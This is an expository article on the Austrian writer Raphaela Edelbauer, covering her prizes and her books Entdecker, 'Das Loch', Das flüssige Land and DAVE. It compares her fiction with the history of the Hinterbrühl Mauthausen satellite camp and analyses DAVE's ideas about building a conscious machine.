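# Raphaela Edelbauer: the career and novels of the Austrian writer

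## Who is Raphaela Edelbauer, and how did she begin as a writer?

Raphaela Edelbauer is an Austrian novelist, born in Vienna in 1990. She is best known for *DAVE*, a novel about an attempt to build a conscious machine, which won the Austrian Book Prize in 2021. Before that, she won the audience prize in 2018 at the Bachmann competition in Klagenfurt, where authors read unpublished texts aloud to a jury, and her first novel was shortlisted for the German Book Prize in 2019. In *Chronotopische Landschaften in den fantastischen Romanen Raphaela Edelbauers*, the literary scholar Lea Baumgart identifies surreal landscapes as the common thread of her work and reads them as allegories of the society that lives in them.

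Edelbauer has published five literary books and a volume of lectures on poetics. The first, *Entdecker. Eine Poetik* (roughly "Discoverers: A Poetics", 2017), is experimental prose. Four novels followed: *Das flüssige Land* (2019, in English *The Liquid Land*), *DAVE* (2021), *Die Inkommensurablen* (2023), which takes place just before the First World War, and *Die echtere Wirklichkeit* (2025), which, according to DAI Heidelberg's *Raphaela Edelbauer*, centres on an activist group fighting for absolute truth. The lecture volume, *Routinen des Vergessens* (2024), came out of a lectureship in Wiesbaden.

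### Education and first publications

Edelbauer grew up in Hinterbrühl in Lower Austria, according to Literaturhaus Wien's *Raphaela Edelbauer* (2019). The fullest account of her early years is in Land Salzburg's *Preise und Stipendien Kunst & Kultur 2018* (2018), a brochure on the winners of the provincial government's arts prizes. Unusually for a novelist, the first entry after her birth and schooling is a talk she gave in 2008, at seventeen or eighteen, at the Ludwig Wittgenstein Symposium, a philosophy conference in the village of Kirchberg am Wechsel.

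The 2008 International Wittgenstein Symposium ran from 10 to 16 August under the title "Reduction and Elimination in Philosophy and the Sciences". To reduce one kind of thing to another is to show that it is nothing over and above the other, as heat is nothing over and above the motion of molecules. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether the mind reduces to the brain in the same way, and several of the best-known participants in that debate, including David Chalmers, Jerry Fodor and Jaegwon Kim, were invited speakers. Edelbauer was not on that list, and Land Salzburg gives no title for her talk, so little can safely be inferred from the theme. It is still relevant to her first book, which performs its own reduction, in a direction that few of the philosophers at Kirchberg would have proposed.

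After leaving school, she studied Sprachkunst ("language arts"), a degree course in literary writing, at the University of Applied Arts Vienna. Her teacher was Robert Schindel, a poet, novelist and director born in 1944, whose best-known book is the novel *Gebürtig* (1992). He became a professor at the university in 2009, according to Suhrkamp's *Robert Schindel turns 80 on 4 April 2024*.

From 2009 on she published texts in literary magazines and anthologies. The magazine pieces that Land Salzburg lists by name date from 2015 to 2018, and some of their titles anticipate her later books. "Entdecker 1" appeared in *JENNY* in 2015, so she was working on her debut at least two years before it came out. In 2016 *Radieschen* printed "Drei Echos von Antiheimat" ("Three Echoes of Anti-Heimat"). *Heimat* means home or homeland, and anti-Heimat novels, which are common in Austria, show the violence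 and suppressed history behind idyllic village life. "Memory Palace", published in *Streckenläufer* in 2017, is named after an ancient technique of memorizing things by placing them in the rooms of an imagined building. "Planskizze für eine Gemeinde" ("Sketch Plan for a Municipality") appeared in *kolik* in early 2018, a few months before *Lichtungen* ran an extract from *Das flüssige Land*. Titles are thin evidence of what a text contains, but these suggest that she was writing about villages, their buried history and imagined buildings well before any large publisher had a book of hers.

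She also supported herself by writing libretti for contemporary operas and taking commissions, including one for the town of Mödling and one for the Austrian women's ministry. In May 2017 a show called *Literazah*, which Land Salzburg describes as an "extreme performance", premiered in Vienna and later went to Berlin. In a portrait for Buchkultur's *Heft 194 1/2021* (2021), Barbara Kadletz found a touch of anarchy in Edelbauer's readings, during which Edelbauer has lifted weights and sketched whole villages on display boards. Kadletz also mentions Edelbauer's contribution to an anthology, *Und wie wir hassen*, in which she rejected the role of *Fräuleinwunder* ("girl wonder"), a label German critics have long applied to young women who publish a successful book.

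### *Entdecker. Eine Poetik*

The Vienna publisher Klever published *Entdecker*, with drawings by the artist Simon Goritschnig, in February 2017. Some pages date it to 2018, perhaps because it won a prize that year, but 2017 is correct. The catalogue entry in the Library of Congress's *Edelbauer, Raphaela* gives a copyright date of 2017, and the record in *Edelbauer, Raphaela (1990-)*, from the German Literature Archive (DLA Marbach), cites Klever's catalogue for spring 2017.

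A poetics is normally a treatise on how literature works, or on how a particular writer approaches it. Edelbauer's poetics, *Entdecker*, has the outward form of a natural history. It opens with "instructions for use", which describe language as the central building block of the world, and then proceeds through six "discoveries". BookBeat lists their titles as microorganisms, minerals, geology, gravitation, states of matter and time. The part on microorganisms is also labelled a bestiary, and the part on geology a cartography.

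Those labels give a fair idea of the method. A bestiary is a medieval book of animals, which could include both the lion and the unicorn because older books described both. Microorganisms entered science only with the microscope, so a bestiary of them treats a field based on observation as if it were based on texts. Turning geology into cartography is a similar move, from the rock itself to a drawn and labelled map of it.

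Edelbauer starts with language, reversing the order of an ordinary geology textbook, in which someone examines the rock and then names and classifies it. In the blurb, the publisher describes setting a poetic logic against modern natural history "with its systematics, combinatorics and logic", and using language to lever it off its hinges. Systematics is the sorting of things into kinds, and combinatorics works out which arrangements a given set of elements allows. Language does something similar when it sorts the world under nouns and builds an endless supply of sentences from a few dozen sounds. Because mineralogists and grammarians both classify and combine, a writer can somewhat plausibly pretend that mineralogy is a branch of grammar.

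The longest passage that Land Salzburg reprints from the book is a single sentence that sets out the whole doctrine in the second person. The narrator tells the reader that they have all their life taken language for a mere medium, a way of describing something behind the words, which is the view most people hold without thinking about it. "But now you understand", the narrator continues, that the walls of the building are language, as are the floor, the wind and the trees swaying outside. The list ends with the reader's own body, whose blood vessels, as they swell and contract, are "nothing other than cosmic verses".

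The list moves from easier cases to harder ones. Walls and floors are easy because a building begins as somebody's plan, and a plan is already a kind of text. Wind and trees are harder because nobody drafted them. The body is the hardest, but it is also the only item for which Edelbauer gives something like a reason, which is that a pulse has a beat, as a line of verse does. The phrase "nothing other than" is also the standard wording of scientific reduction, as in "lightning is nothing other than an electrical discharge". Edelbauer uses it to reduce the pulse to the poem, whereas a physiologist would do the reverse.

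This is weak as philosophy, because the sentence describes a conversion without any argument for it, and a similar rhythm in blood and verse does not turn one into the other. But the subtitle is "A Poetics", and the claim is literally true inside a book. The building around the "you" of that sentence has no walls except the word "walls", and the wind outside blows only because the sentence describes it blowing. Read this way, the passage accurately describes what happens to anyone who enters a work of fiction, and the physics and zoology around it show how much a writer can build with words alone.

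### The Rauris Literature Prize

In 2018 *Entdecker* won the Rauris Literature Prize. The province of Salzburg gives this award, worth 8,000 euros, for the best first book of prose from the preceding year, so *Entdecker* was published in 2017. Three jurors, one each from Germany, Austria and Switzerland, choose the winner, who receives the prize at a literary festival in the village of Rauris. *Rauriser Preisträgerinnen und Preisträger* (Rauriser Literaturtage, 2022) lists the winners since Bodo Hell in 1972. They include Franz Innerhofer, who won in 1975 for *Schöne Tage*, one of the novels from which the anti-Heimat tradition grew.

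The 2018 jurors, Sandra Kegel, Harald Klauhs and Beat Mazenauer, were unanimous. They called the book both a scientific approach to poetry and a poetic approach to science, and they praised Goritschnig's drawings. They mainly argued by comparing the book with the "Chandos letter" of 1902, a short fiction by the Austrian writer Hugo von Hofmannsthal. In it, a young English lord named Chandos explains in a letter to the philosopher Francis Bacon why he has stopped writing. He complains that abstract words now fall apart in his mouth like mouldy mushrooms. The letter became the classic statement of the modern writer's doubt that language can describe the world at all.

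The jurors wrote that words do not rot in Edelbauer's work and that she instead creates the whole world out of them, tracing zoology, geology, geography, physics, medicine and chemistry back to the origin of language. They added that this reversal places her in Hofmannsthal's tradition, which seems right. Both texts start from the same worry about what lies "behind" language. Chandos despairs because he assumes that there is a world beyond words and that words no longer reach it. Edelbauer's narrator drops that assumption and so has no reason to despair. Bacon, to whom Chandos writes, strengthens the comparison, though the jury did not mention him. He was a great advocate of a science founded on observation, and *Entdecker* takes its subject matter from the sciences that came after him.

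The jurors also conceded that the book is not easy to read, since readers have to be open to something new. They treated this as part of the case for the prize, because they wanted to honour her literary daring, and they promised readers surprising insights, unusual images and subtle humour in return for the effort. They called *Entdecker* the most unusual and quick-witted German-language debut of the year. The warning is more telling because a prize citation is meant to promote the book. The festival's own programme, Rauriser Literaturtage's *FRÜHE.JAHRE* (2018), quotes the citation but leaves out the warning, going from the "unexplored territories of literature" straight to the praise of her eulogy to language.

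By then she was finishing a novel, *Das flüssige Land*, with a grant for 2017–18 from the Deutscher Literaturfonds, a German fund for literature.

### How the larger prizes work

The Rauris prize goes to a finished first book, whereas authors at the Bachmann competition read an unpublished text aloud. The competition is named after the poet Ingeborg Bachmann, who was born in Klagenfurt. A juror invites each author, and Klaus Kastberger invited Edelbauer in 2018. The jurors debate each text in public after the reading. At the end they vote on the awards, the main one being the Ingeborg Bachmann Prize, and hold run-offs between the leading candidates.

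The public chooses the winner of the audience prize online, independently of the jury. In 2018 the prize carried 7,000 euros from a bank and a 5,000-euro stipend as Klagenfurt's writer in residence. The public and the jury judged the same readings that year but chose different favourites. stol.it's *Bachmann-Preis geht an Tanja Maljartschuk* reports that Edelbauer reached the run-offs with "Das Loch" ("The Hole") and repeatedly lost in the jury's voting, but won the online vote.

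The two national book prizes are awarded for published books, and nobody has to perform. The German Book Prize goes each year to the best novel in German, chosen from a longlist of twenty titles and then a shortlist of six. Writers of any nationality are eligible, so Austrians compete on equal terms. A place on the shortlist is a distinction in itself, and Edelbauer reached it in 2019 with *Das flüssige Land*. *Die Inkommensurablen* made the longlist in 2023.

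The annual Austrian Book Prize has its own longlist and shortlist, and a separate prize for debuts. In 2019, Edelbauer was one of three nominees for the debut prize with *Das flüssige Land*, according to Kadletz in Buchkultur. Literaturhaus Wien is less specific, listing the novel on the shortlists of both the German and the Austrian prize. Edelbauer won the main Austrian prize two years later with *DAVE*.

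## How did a story about a hole under a town become her first novel?

Edelbauer was already writing *Das flüssige Land* (2019) on a grant when she read her story "Das Loch" at the 2018 competition in Klagenfurt. She had signed a contract for the novel with the publisher Klett-Cotta shortly before the competition, as stol.it reported at the time. The story is therefore better understood as a short treatment of material she was already turning into a novel than as the novel's origin. Both have a sinking town with the same crime underneath it, but their narrators are different people, which explains many of the other differences between them.

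### "Das Loch"

The narrator is an engineer who fills cavities for a living. A town in the Austrian mountains has hired him because it stands on an old lime mine and the ground is giving way. In *Das Loch*, the competition text published by the Austrian broadcaster ORF, he begins by offering to speak about the *Verhältnisse*, a German word for both "circumstances" and "ratios", and immediately gives measurements. The temperature underground is a constant eight degrees and the humidity is 95 to 100 per cent. The main shaft, under the market square, is at least 50 metres wide and 200 deep. In the same tone, he mentions that two hundred years ago the miners had to put out their horses' eyes, because no horse that could see would have gone down there.

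The townspeople have lived with the subsidence for decades and treat the damage as a household chore. In the 1950s and 60s they replaced splintered door frames before the children came home from school. By the 1980s every housewife had a tube of grout in the cupboard. One summer day the water vanished from the public swimming pool within seconds and left the bathers sitting on the dry floor, with the ladder out of reach above them. Nobody talked about that either, and the mayor wants the repair kept quiet because publicity would hurt property prices.

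On the day he arrives, the engineer lowers an ultrasound probe into the mine and measures a volume that differs from the municipality's figures. This bothers him mainly because he might have made a mistake. He follows a fixed procedure, in which his crew first braces the earth from inside with iron props and pushes the galleries back towards their original position. They then clamp in an artificial foundation, inject a chemical that kills every worm and microorganism in the soil, and finally pour in quartz sand, sintered bauxite and concrete. The forest floor above will die, but the houses and their second garages will stay upright.

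The day before the filling trucks come, he measures again, finds the same discrepancy and for once gives in to curiosity. He walks into the mine with a searchlight and reaches a hall 20 metres high, where someone seems to have tried to blast the rock. The hall opens onto passages that aren't on any of his plans. Then his pager goes off, and he collects himself and walks back out.

Just before this scene, Edelbauer describes a massacre at the mine that the engineer never mentions in connection with his measurements. At Easter 1945, prisoners from a satellite camp of the Mauthausen concentration camp are assembling aircraft parts underground. Ten guards, six of them barely of age, have orders to kill 800 men and save ammunition. They take the prisoners forty at a time, make them lie on their backs in the frost and inject petrol just below the breastbone. A needle in the heart kills within minutes,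 but the guards miss a third of the time, and a needle in the lung causes hours of cramps and suffocation. Edelbauer keeps a running total throughout the passage: 40 plus 40 is 80, plus 40 is 120, and so on past 500. When the digging wears the guards out, they bury the dying alive. Once the ground is full, they lock the remaining men behind a fire door in one of the deepest galleries.

This is more or less the voice that has just explained how to fill a mine. It presents mass murder as a problem of capacity, with too few workers, too little space and a known error rate. The wording is another link, since the engineer speaks of injecting his chemical under the earth's "skin". Near the end of the account, the language suddenly changes. The guards come out of the mine and see that the stone has been rolled away and bodies are working their way out of the grave. A few lines later there is a phrase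 about trembling and terror, and the next line is "Then, at last, shots." The rolled-away stone and the phrase both come from the Gospel of Mark, and are close to Luther's wording for the women at the empty tomb on Easter morning.

After the filling begins, the engineer gives a lift to a young woman who has been watching him for days. She mentions that the municipality bought back a plot by the main road in March, "after the finds", and he does not ask what anyone found. She wonders whether it isn't a pity about everything that was still in the mountain, the whole history of the region. He finishes her sentence by saying that it is full of a mixture based on lignite ash, which is now hardening. His job is technical feasibility, and he never visits the same municipality twice. He has no stake in the town and is not deliberately covering anything up.

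### What happened at Hinterbrühl

Edelbauer does not name the town, but she grew up in Hinterbrühl, south of Vienna, where a disused mine housed a Mauthausen satellite camp. Readers can check her version against two articles in the yearbook of the Mauthausen Memorial (2012), one by the historian Bertrand Perz and one by Roman Fröhlich.

The real mine produced gypsum, not lime. It closed after flooding in 1912 and reopened as a show cave for tourists in 1932. In May 1944 the authorities assigned it to the aircraft maker Heinkel, which used prisoners there to build the He 162, a small jet fighter. Perz estimates that up to 1,600 prisoners worked in the cave. Mauthausen Komitee Österreich, a remembrance association, puts the figure at up to 1,700 in *Locations of former concentration and satellite camps*. ANED, the Italian association of former deportees, dates the camp from September 1944 to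 1 April 1945. The historian David Wingeate Pike describes the camp's last night.

| | "Das Loch" | Historians and memorial associations |
|---|---|---|
| Work underground | 13 months | about six months (ANED) |
| Killings in the camp | Easter Monday, 2 April 1945 | before the march left on Easter Sunday, 1 April (Mauthausen Memorial) |
| Number killed there | 800 | 50 (Mauthausen Memorial); 54 selected (Pike) |
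| Prisoners on the march | 1,200 | 1,884 (Mauthausen Memorial) |
| Destination | Burgenland | Mauthausen (Mauthausen Memorial) |
| Order to inject prisoners | yes | yes (Pike) |

The camp, the aircraft work, the evacuation at Easter and the order to give injections are therefore historical. Edelbauer's total of 2,000 prisoners is also close, since the 1,884 marchers and the 50 murdered men make 1,934. But she changed how that total divides, multiplying the number killed in the camp by sixteen. The ten guards, the batches of forty and the men climbing out of the grave do not appear in these accounts. Investigators exhumed 51 bodies from the site on 17 January 1946, which supports the lower figure.

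Edelbauer needed the dead to be under the town, but most of the real deaths happened on the roads of Lower and Upper Austria, during the march to Mauthausen. The prisoners covered more than 200 kilometres in a week, and 1,624 arrived, 260 fewer than had set out. Perz writes that guards shot at least 150 and that the SS listed 56 as missing or escaped, while Fröhlich counts at least 204 dead. Fröhlich's figure fits the total better, because 204 dead and 56 missing or escaped add up to 260. In the story, the column leaves quietly for Burgenland, and Edelbauer does not follow it any further. Burgenland lies to the east, towards the Red Army that the real evacuation was meant to escape.

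She also changed who was guilty, which matters more than the numbers. According to Pike, the SS officer in charge, Anton Streitwieser, ordered several prisoner-doctors to inject the men who could not walk. They all refused, and he looked for others who would do it. Streitwieser also commanded the parent camp in Vienna, where the guards were mainly air force soldiers, according to Mauthausen Komitee Österreich's *Satellite Camp Floridsdorf*. In Edelbauer's story, people say the killers were "lads from the village", but neither Perz nor Fröhlich reports anything like this. Nobody in "Das Loch" corresponds to Streitwieser, whom a court in Cologne sentenced to life imprisonment in 1967, mostly for crimes at other camps.

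Taken as history, this would be unfair to Hinterbrühl, but the satire has considerable basis in the village's conduct after the war. The cave was open to visitors again by 1948. In the mid-1980s local pupils carried out an oral-history project, which led to a group that campaigned from 1987 for a plaque in the cave. The cave's manager agreed, but most of the municipal council was very sceptical. The compromise was a plaque for the prisoners with a smaller one below it for 36 people who died in air raids on the factory. In Fröhlich's view, this puts the victims of Nazi terror on the same level as villagers of the perpetrators' generation. An association then bought the last unbuilt plots of the camp and opened a memorial there in November 1989. Vandals defaced the memorial stone in January 2004, and as late as 2012 guides in the cave usually mentioned the prisoners only briefly. The memorial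 in "Das Loch" limits remembrance to an exactly measured radius, with room for about two dozen gladioli.

### The competition

Edelbauer was the only Austrian among the fourteen authors who read in Klagenfurt that year. Hubert Winkels, who chaired the jury, said that the competition had a long tradition of experimental writing but that well-told stories now counted for more. According to stol.it, the jurors chose texts that used language unobtrusively, as a means to an end. Tanja Maljartschuk won the main prize of 25,000 euros for "Frösche im Meer", about the loneliness of a migrant labourer and an old woman with dementia.

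That may help to explain why "Das Loch" reached the run-offs but lost them. It has a strong plot, but its language draws attention to itself. The engineer compares his work to a colonoscopy, a gynaecological examination and a botox treatment, sometimes within a page or two of each other. Online voters still gave Edelbauer the audience prize. She also won the authors' swimming race in the Wörthersee. According to stol.it, the book contract was worth considerably more than the prize.

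### *Das flüssige Land*

The novel begins in the early hours of 21 September 2007. Ruth, a physicist in Vienna, has lost her parents in an accident and learns that they wanted to be buried in Groß-Einland, the town where they grew up. She knows it only from their vague stories. As Baumgart recounts, the search takes several days although the distance is short, because the provincial government has no record of the place, and Ruth finally reaches it by a forest track. A countess presides over a strict social hierarchy, people wear old-fashioned clothes, and the internet has not caught on. Centuries of lime mining have hollowed out the ground. As the damage gets worse, people have to climb through the streets and stretch ropes across the town hall square so that the sinking ground does not swallow anyone. They never discuss why they need these precautions.

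Ruth comes to arrange a funeral and stays for years. During that time she works on her *Habilitation*, the thesis that qualifies an academic for a professorship. Its subject is the block universe, the theory that past, present and future all exist together and that time is more like a direction in space than something that passes. The usual argument for it starts from special relativity. If two events a distance Δx apart are simultaneous for one observer, then for a second observer moving along the line between them at an everyday speed v, they are separated in time by about vΔx/c², where c is the speed of light. Neither observer is wrong, so no single "now" holds everywhere. If no moment is objectively the present, it is hard to maintain that only the present is real, although philosophers still argue about that step.

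A block universe is useful to a novelist writing about a buried crime, because in it April 1945 is as real as September 2007 and just lies somewhere else, as a cellar lies under a house.

Edelbauer also distorts the flow of time inside the town. On the telephone, Ruth tells her aunt in Vienna that she has been away for three years, but her aunt says it has been six. A passage elsewhere in the book describes how a black hole's gravitation distorts space and time, and Baumgart leaves open whether Ruth is simply unreliable or the hole has some of the properties of a black hole. The discrepancy is in the right direction, because clocks close to a black hole run slow by a factor of √(1 − r_s/r), where r_s is the radius of its horizon and r the distance from its centre. If three years for Ruth are six for her aunt, the factor is one half, which puts Ruth at four thirds of the horizon's radius from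 the centre. A village could not survive there, and the novel's other dates are also inconsistent, so the physics is best read as an image.

Edelbauer kept the contents of the hole almost the same as in "Das Loch", including the 800 dead and the petrol injections. In the novel, the bodies are spread through side branches of the hole, under public squares and private plots, so nearly everyone in town has a reason to leave the ground undisturbed. The villagers' part in the killings is undeniable but impossible to prove.

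The filler also changed in the novel. Ruth is supposed to find a way to stop the sinking, and Baumgart describes her solution as injecting petrol into the ground, which kills the plants above. The repair and the murder now involve the same substance, whereas in the story they were similar only in wording and gesture. Baumgart adds that the treatment would make it impossible to recover the victims, and cites the scholar Rebecca Wismeg-Kammerlander's point that it literally cements the status quo.

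The larger difference is that the engineer can drive away. He has never heard of the town before the job and forgets it afterwards, so he fails by not asking about it. Ruth's parents came from the town and hardly talked about it, but her own research leads her to the murdered prisoners. She is more troubling than the engineer because her method would still seal them in, and she cannot plead ignorance.

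The extra length also has a drawback. Nobody in "Das Loch" explains what the hole means, but in the novel Ruth talks with a stranger about the Dreamtime of Aboriginal Australian mythology, in which ancestors continually create the landscape without the living noticing any change. The stranger concludes that this turns the whole world into metaphor. The idea fits Groß-Einland very well, perhaps too well, because it gives readers an interpretation they could have reached alone.

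### Reception

The jury of the German Book Prize liked this quality. Its comment in *Die Shortlist*, a set of profiles of the six finalists of 2019, praises a "super-metaphor" that joins the physical, psychological, historical and linguistic worlds. The jurors called the setting a Kafkaesque topography and the book uncanny, exciting and absurd. One could object that when a hole stands for gravity, the unconscious, language and the Nazi past, the murdered prisoners become only one subject among several. "Das Loch" does not have that problem, because its running total leaves room for little else. The prize went to Saša Stanišić for *Herkunft*, which also involves a journey to the family's village.

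The publisher's blurb for the 2022 paperback of Edelbauer's *Das flüssige Land* mentions the Theodor Körner Prize and a place on the Austrian Book Prize shortlist. The shortlist place probably refers to her nomination for the debut award. Scribe published Jen Calleja's English translation, *The Liquid Land*, in 2021.

Critics have repeatedly read the book as an anti-Heimat novel, and Baumgart agrees that the parallels are clear. She quotes a list of the genre's typical subjects that includes environmental destruction, mass tourism and the suppression of the past. All three appear in Groß-Einland, which eventually wants to become a tourist attraction at the expense of both the landscape and the truth. Hermann Gätje, another scholar she cites, connects the dying vegetation with the climate debate. The buried crime is also an old subject in Austrian fiction. Hans Lebert built *Die Wolfshaut*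 (1960) around the murder of forced labourers in a village called Schweigen, or "silence". What Edelbauer adds to the tradition is mostly physical, in that the ground sinks under the villagers even if they keep quiet.

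## What does DAVE say about building a conscious machine, and what does its author say?

Edelbauer's novel *DAVE* (2021) is science fiction, set at an unspecified date in a sealed laboratory the size of a city, whose inhabitants have never been outside. Everyone there works, directly or indirectly, on Dave, a computer that they hope will become the first machine with human-like consciousness and unlimited intelligence. M. A. Orthofer, reviewing the novel in the complete review on 27 January 2021, gives the population as 118,998, including 11,654 programmers who work in three shifts.

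The inhabitants believe that overpopulation and climate change have made the rest of the planet uninhabitable. They have learned this only from the lessons of a Dr Babusch, who teaches that humankind is too stupid to survive without an all-knowing machine. The floors of the building correspond to social rank, with the service staff at the bottom. Even doctors count as "first-floor" people. A nearly blind old woman still sells coffee alongside her daughter, who is in her seventies.

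### The plot

The narrator, Syz, is a 28-year-old programmer. In the first chapter he wakes from a nap and goes to train Khatun, a doctor who is moving into programming because she has realised she doesn't like people. He falls in love with her while they walk in circles around the open-plan office. That night the computer overheats, and thousands of people tear cables out of the servers by hand. Syz ends up with an administrator's pass that opens every door in the laboratory and has a blank grey space where the photograph should be.

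According to New Books in German's *Dave*, kidnappers bundle Syz into the central laboratory one night. The director tells him that Dave needs a single personality and that Syz will provide it. He is to recount his formative memories over 200 sessions, and the scientists will load them into the machine. They say an algorithm picked him, and they offer him a large pay rise.

Then Syz's memories become inconsistent. In *Beyond Knowledge*, Brandstetter (2025) traces the discrepancies through the novel. Syz recalls watching a lobotomy as a young man, although doctors gave up the operation centuries ago. When he meets Khatun again, he thinks seven months and three days have passed, but she thinks it has been two days. A personnel file shows that his vanished predecessor, Arthur Witteg, once had the same conversations with Khatun and married her. In the two-hundredth session, the head of research,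 Fröhlich, addresses Syz as "Arthur".

Syz gets out of the building and finds a hot wasteland full of rubbish, where he meets Khatun and realises from the way she talks that she is a program. In a restaurant lined with mirrors, his reflection steps out of its frame and sits down in front of him. The reflection is Witteg, who makes Syz promise to kill him and then explains everything, but Syz breaks the promise. Back in the laboratory, he works out that Mandelbrot, an older acquaintance who has been dropping hints, is another version of Witteg, and that he himself is Dave. The laboratory and everyone in it are a simulation. The system restarts, Syz forgets what he has learned, and he wakes from a nap as the alarm sounds for the late shift.

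### Why a machine would need to be somebody

The laboratory originally writes down human competence one situation at a time, in small programs called SCRIPTs. Each SCRIPT covers a situation such as ordering in a restaurant or returning a compliment, and each programmer writes one a month. The idea has a real precedent from 1977, when the American researchers Roger Schank and Robert Abelson proposed that people understand everyday events through "scripts". Their standard example was a visit to a restaurant.

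On her first evening, Khatun starts calculating how many scripts the programmers can write. Four thousand programmers writing twelve scripts a year each would produce 48,000 a year, and about half a million already exist. Syz replies that any idiot has millions of them. At that rate, writing two million would take more than forty years, and Dave would still have no way to select the right script for each situation.

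The overheating demonstrates that second difficulty. It begins with a routine test called "Inviting someone", in which Dave mixes up subject and object, cuts up the guest, puts him in the pot with onions and serves the beef a glass of wine. Syz's friend Pawel, who has watched the recording, finds this part quite funny. But then Dave starts loading scripts that have nothing to do with dinner, such as following a signpost or hammering a nail into a wall. The number rises from 200 to 4,000 and then to 10,000, and none stops. Dave has no reason to prefer any of them. Philosophers call a broad version of this the frame problem. A system with a great deal of knowledge has to ignore nearly all of it at any given moment, and it can't do so by checking every item for relevance.

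The scientists' answer is the person hypothesis. As Baumgart reconstructs it, Dave can make decisions only if it can set priorities, which depend on motivation. Setting priorities also requires some individuality, and therefore a personality, so the scientists have to model Dave on one particular human being. They want Syz's memories rather than more scripts because a story about his childhood includes what he feared and wanted at the time.

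An agent needs priorities, but it doesn't have to be modeled on a person to have them. A chess program ranks its possible moves by a score, without any childhood to draw on. Edelbauer supplies this counterexample herself in a chapter on the heroes of early computing, which mentions the 1960s chess program Mac Hack and Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997. A defender of the hypothesis could answer that chess has one goal, whereas ordinary life has many that conflict, and that a human being is at least a working example of how to weigh them. That would make copying a person convenient but not necessary. It would also matter a great deal which person the scientists copied. Syz's father drilled him relentlessly in mathematics and mistreated him, and Dave would inherit whatever effect that had on Syz's priorities.

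Khatun's simpler objection is that nobody seems to have agreed on what problem Dave is meant to solve. She suspects that the laboratory is building a universal device and will look for uses afterwards. Syz answers that the Wright brothers didn't need to know where they would fly. That reply works for aeroplanes, because the pilot picks the destination, but not for a machine with priorities of its own. Fröhlich avoids the question by proposing to abolish the idea of a problem. Meanwhile, the inhabitants have split into transhumanists, who want to merge with the machine and live for ever, and "Neoterrans", who want to keep their bodies and carry human knowledge across the universe with Dave as their assistant.

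### Mirrors and restarts

Copying a person is not enough to give Dave a self. According to Baumgart, the novel's reasoning is that intelligence requires self-knowledge, but a program's account of itself always comes from its programmer. If the programmer adds the line "you are Dave", the machine can repeat it without having found anything out.

Witteg gets around this by planting "mirrors", small inconsistencies in Dave's world that make Dave investigate. The missing months with Khatun seem to be one of them. If Dave follows them up and discovers what it is, it will have made the discovery itself. The mirrors are also a security measure, since a machine that pursues its own agenda is harder for people to misuse.

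When Syz recognises Witteg as himself, he knows at least one thing that Witteg does not, namely that they are the same person. Baumgart explains that this difference prevents complete identification, so a self can fully recognise itself only in a future version that already knows they are the same. The real Witteg, who has kept ageing outside the simulation, therefore writes his older self into it as Mandelbrot. The solution is ingenious, but the problem is doubtful, because people often recognise themselves in childhood photographs although the child in the picture knows nothing about it.

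A more serious problem is that Witteg put the mirrors there. Dave follows a trail that somebody else laid, so its self-knowledge has an outside source. One could reply that children learn to recognise themselves in mirrors their parents hung, and the recognition is still their own. But if an outside source is harmless in that case, the argument against simply programming a self is much weaker.

It is also unclear what the mirrors are supposed to produce. Syz is sleepy, embarrassed and in love within the first dozen pages, long before he has solved anything. If his narration is to be believed, Dave is conscious from the beginning and later learns who he is. Having experiences is different from knowing who one is, and a newborn baby presumably has experiences without that knowledge. Edelbauer blurs the two from the prologue on, in which the cosmos becomes conscious of itself when the first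 bacterium flicks its flagellum. By that standard, the programmers had built a conscious machine years earlier. Near the end, Dave describes his own awakening in almost the same words as the prologue, a parallel that Baumgart credits the scholar Charlotte Coch with noticing.

The security measure that protects Dave from people does nothing to protect them from Dave, whose agenda would derive from Witteg's character. Fröhlich accuses Witteg of arrogance and megalomania.

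Dave never pursues an agenda. Whenever he understands what he is, a programmed loop restarts the simulation and deletes his memory of the previous run. The mirrors suggest that he has to forget the answer in order to discover it, because an answer stored from the start would once again be something he had been given. Nobody can misuse such a machine, because it spends all its time finding out who it is. Brandstetter sees the only way out in the promise that Syz breaks, which would end the loop with the death of its author.

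Brandstetter also argues that Syz ends up "beyond knowledge", both knowing and not knowing. She starts from the philosopher Rik Peels's classification of ignorance. At first, Syz has never considered that he might be anyone but a programmer. As the hints accumulate, he suspends judgement or refuses to believe them. He finally knows, and then the restart returns him to ignorance, though traces of the knowledge persist in the simulated world. But it seems enough to say that Syz knows at the end of a run and has forgotten by the start of the next. The traces are not yet knowledge, because nobody has understood them.

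### A building made of memories

The laboratory is Witteg's memory palace, an imagined building in which he stores what he wants to remember. Cicero traced the technique to the Greek poet Simonides, who had just left a banquet when the roof fell in and identified the crushed guests by remembering where each had been sitting. The story suits Edelbauer, who had just written a novel about bodies under a collapsing town. At the start of the sessions, the scientists give Syz *The Art of Memory*, Frances Yates's classic history of the subject, so he studies the method while living inside an example of it.

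The people around Syz are Witteg's acquaintances, and the main hall corresponds to the campus where Witteg studied. Syz eventually concludes, "I had no head at all, I had only the room." Everything in the building comes from one man's mind, unlike the buried past in *Das flüssige Land*, which belonged to a whole town.

A memory palace should stay as it is, because losing a room means losing what was stored in it. The one in DAVE changes all the time. People leave their quarters at six in the morning and find new walls when they come home at eight in the evening, and Syz bangs his head on a wall where he remembers a window. Baumgart connects the rebuilding with Dave's progress, since the building changes more as Dave's awareness grows. Brandstetter thinks the constant changes defeat the purpose of the palace. These readings are compatible, because a mind has to rearrange what it already contains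 when it learns something, while an archive has to keep everything in place.

The novel is circular too. Its last paragraph returns to the opening of the first chapter, including the alarm and some lines by T. S. Eliot that Pawel has written over the door. Eliot writes that all our exploring will end where we started, and that we will then know the place for the first time. Syz looks at the lines and feels they should remind him of something. Mandelbrot explains this kind of time with an idea from the science-fiction writer Philip K. Dick, who compared it to a long-playing record. The whole record is there at once, wherever the needle is, so it is possible to remember the future.

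Coch, whom Brandstetter cites, finds that the repetition empties Eliot's lines and leaves a loop without information. This is true for Syz, who arrives where he started and recognises nothing. Eliot's promise comes true only for the reader, who can go back to the first chapter and get jokes that nobody could get the first time. On the first page, two of Syz's colleagues have spent two hours failing to program a loop that any first-year student could manage. Syz is sure he has seen Khatun's face before. One of the scripts that flood Dave's memory before the breakdown is "Planning a renovation".

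### Prizes and reviews

*DAVE* won the Austrian Book Prize in 2021. It was also nominated as best German-language novel for the Kurd-Laßwitz-Preis and the Deutscher Science Fiction Preis, the two best-known German science fiction awards, according to Author Wars' *DAVE*, an online database entry. This combination of literary and science fiction honors is unusual. Baumgart finds the prestige of Edelbauer's novels surprising because German-language critics generally give fantastic literature little recognition.

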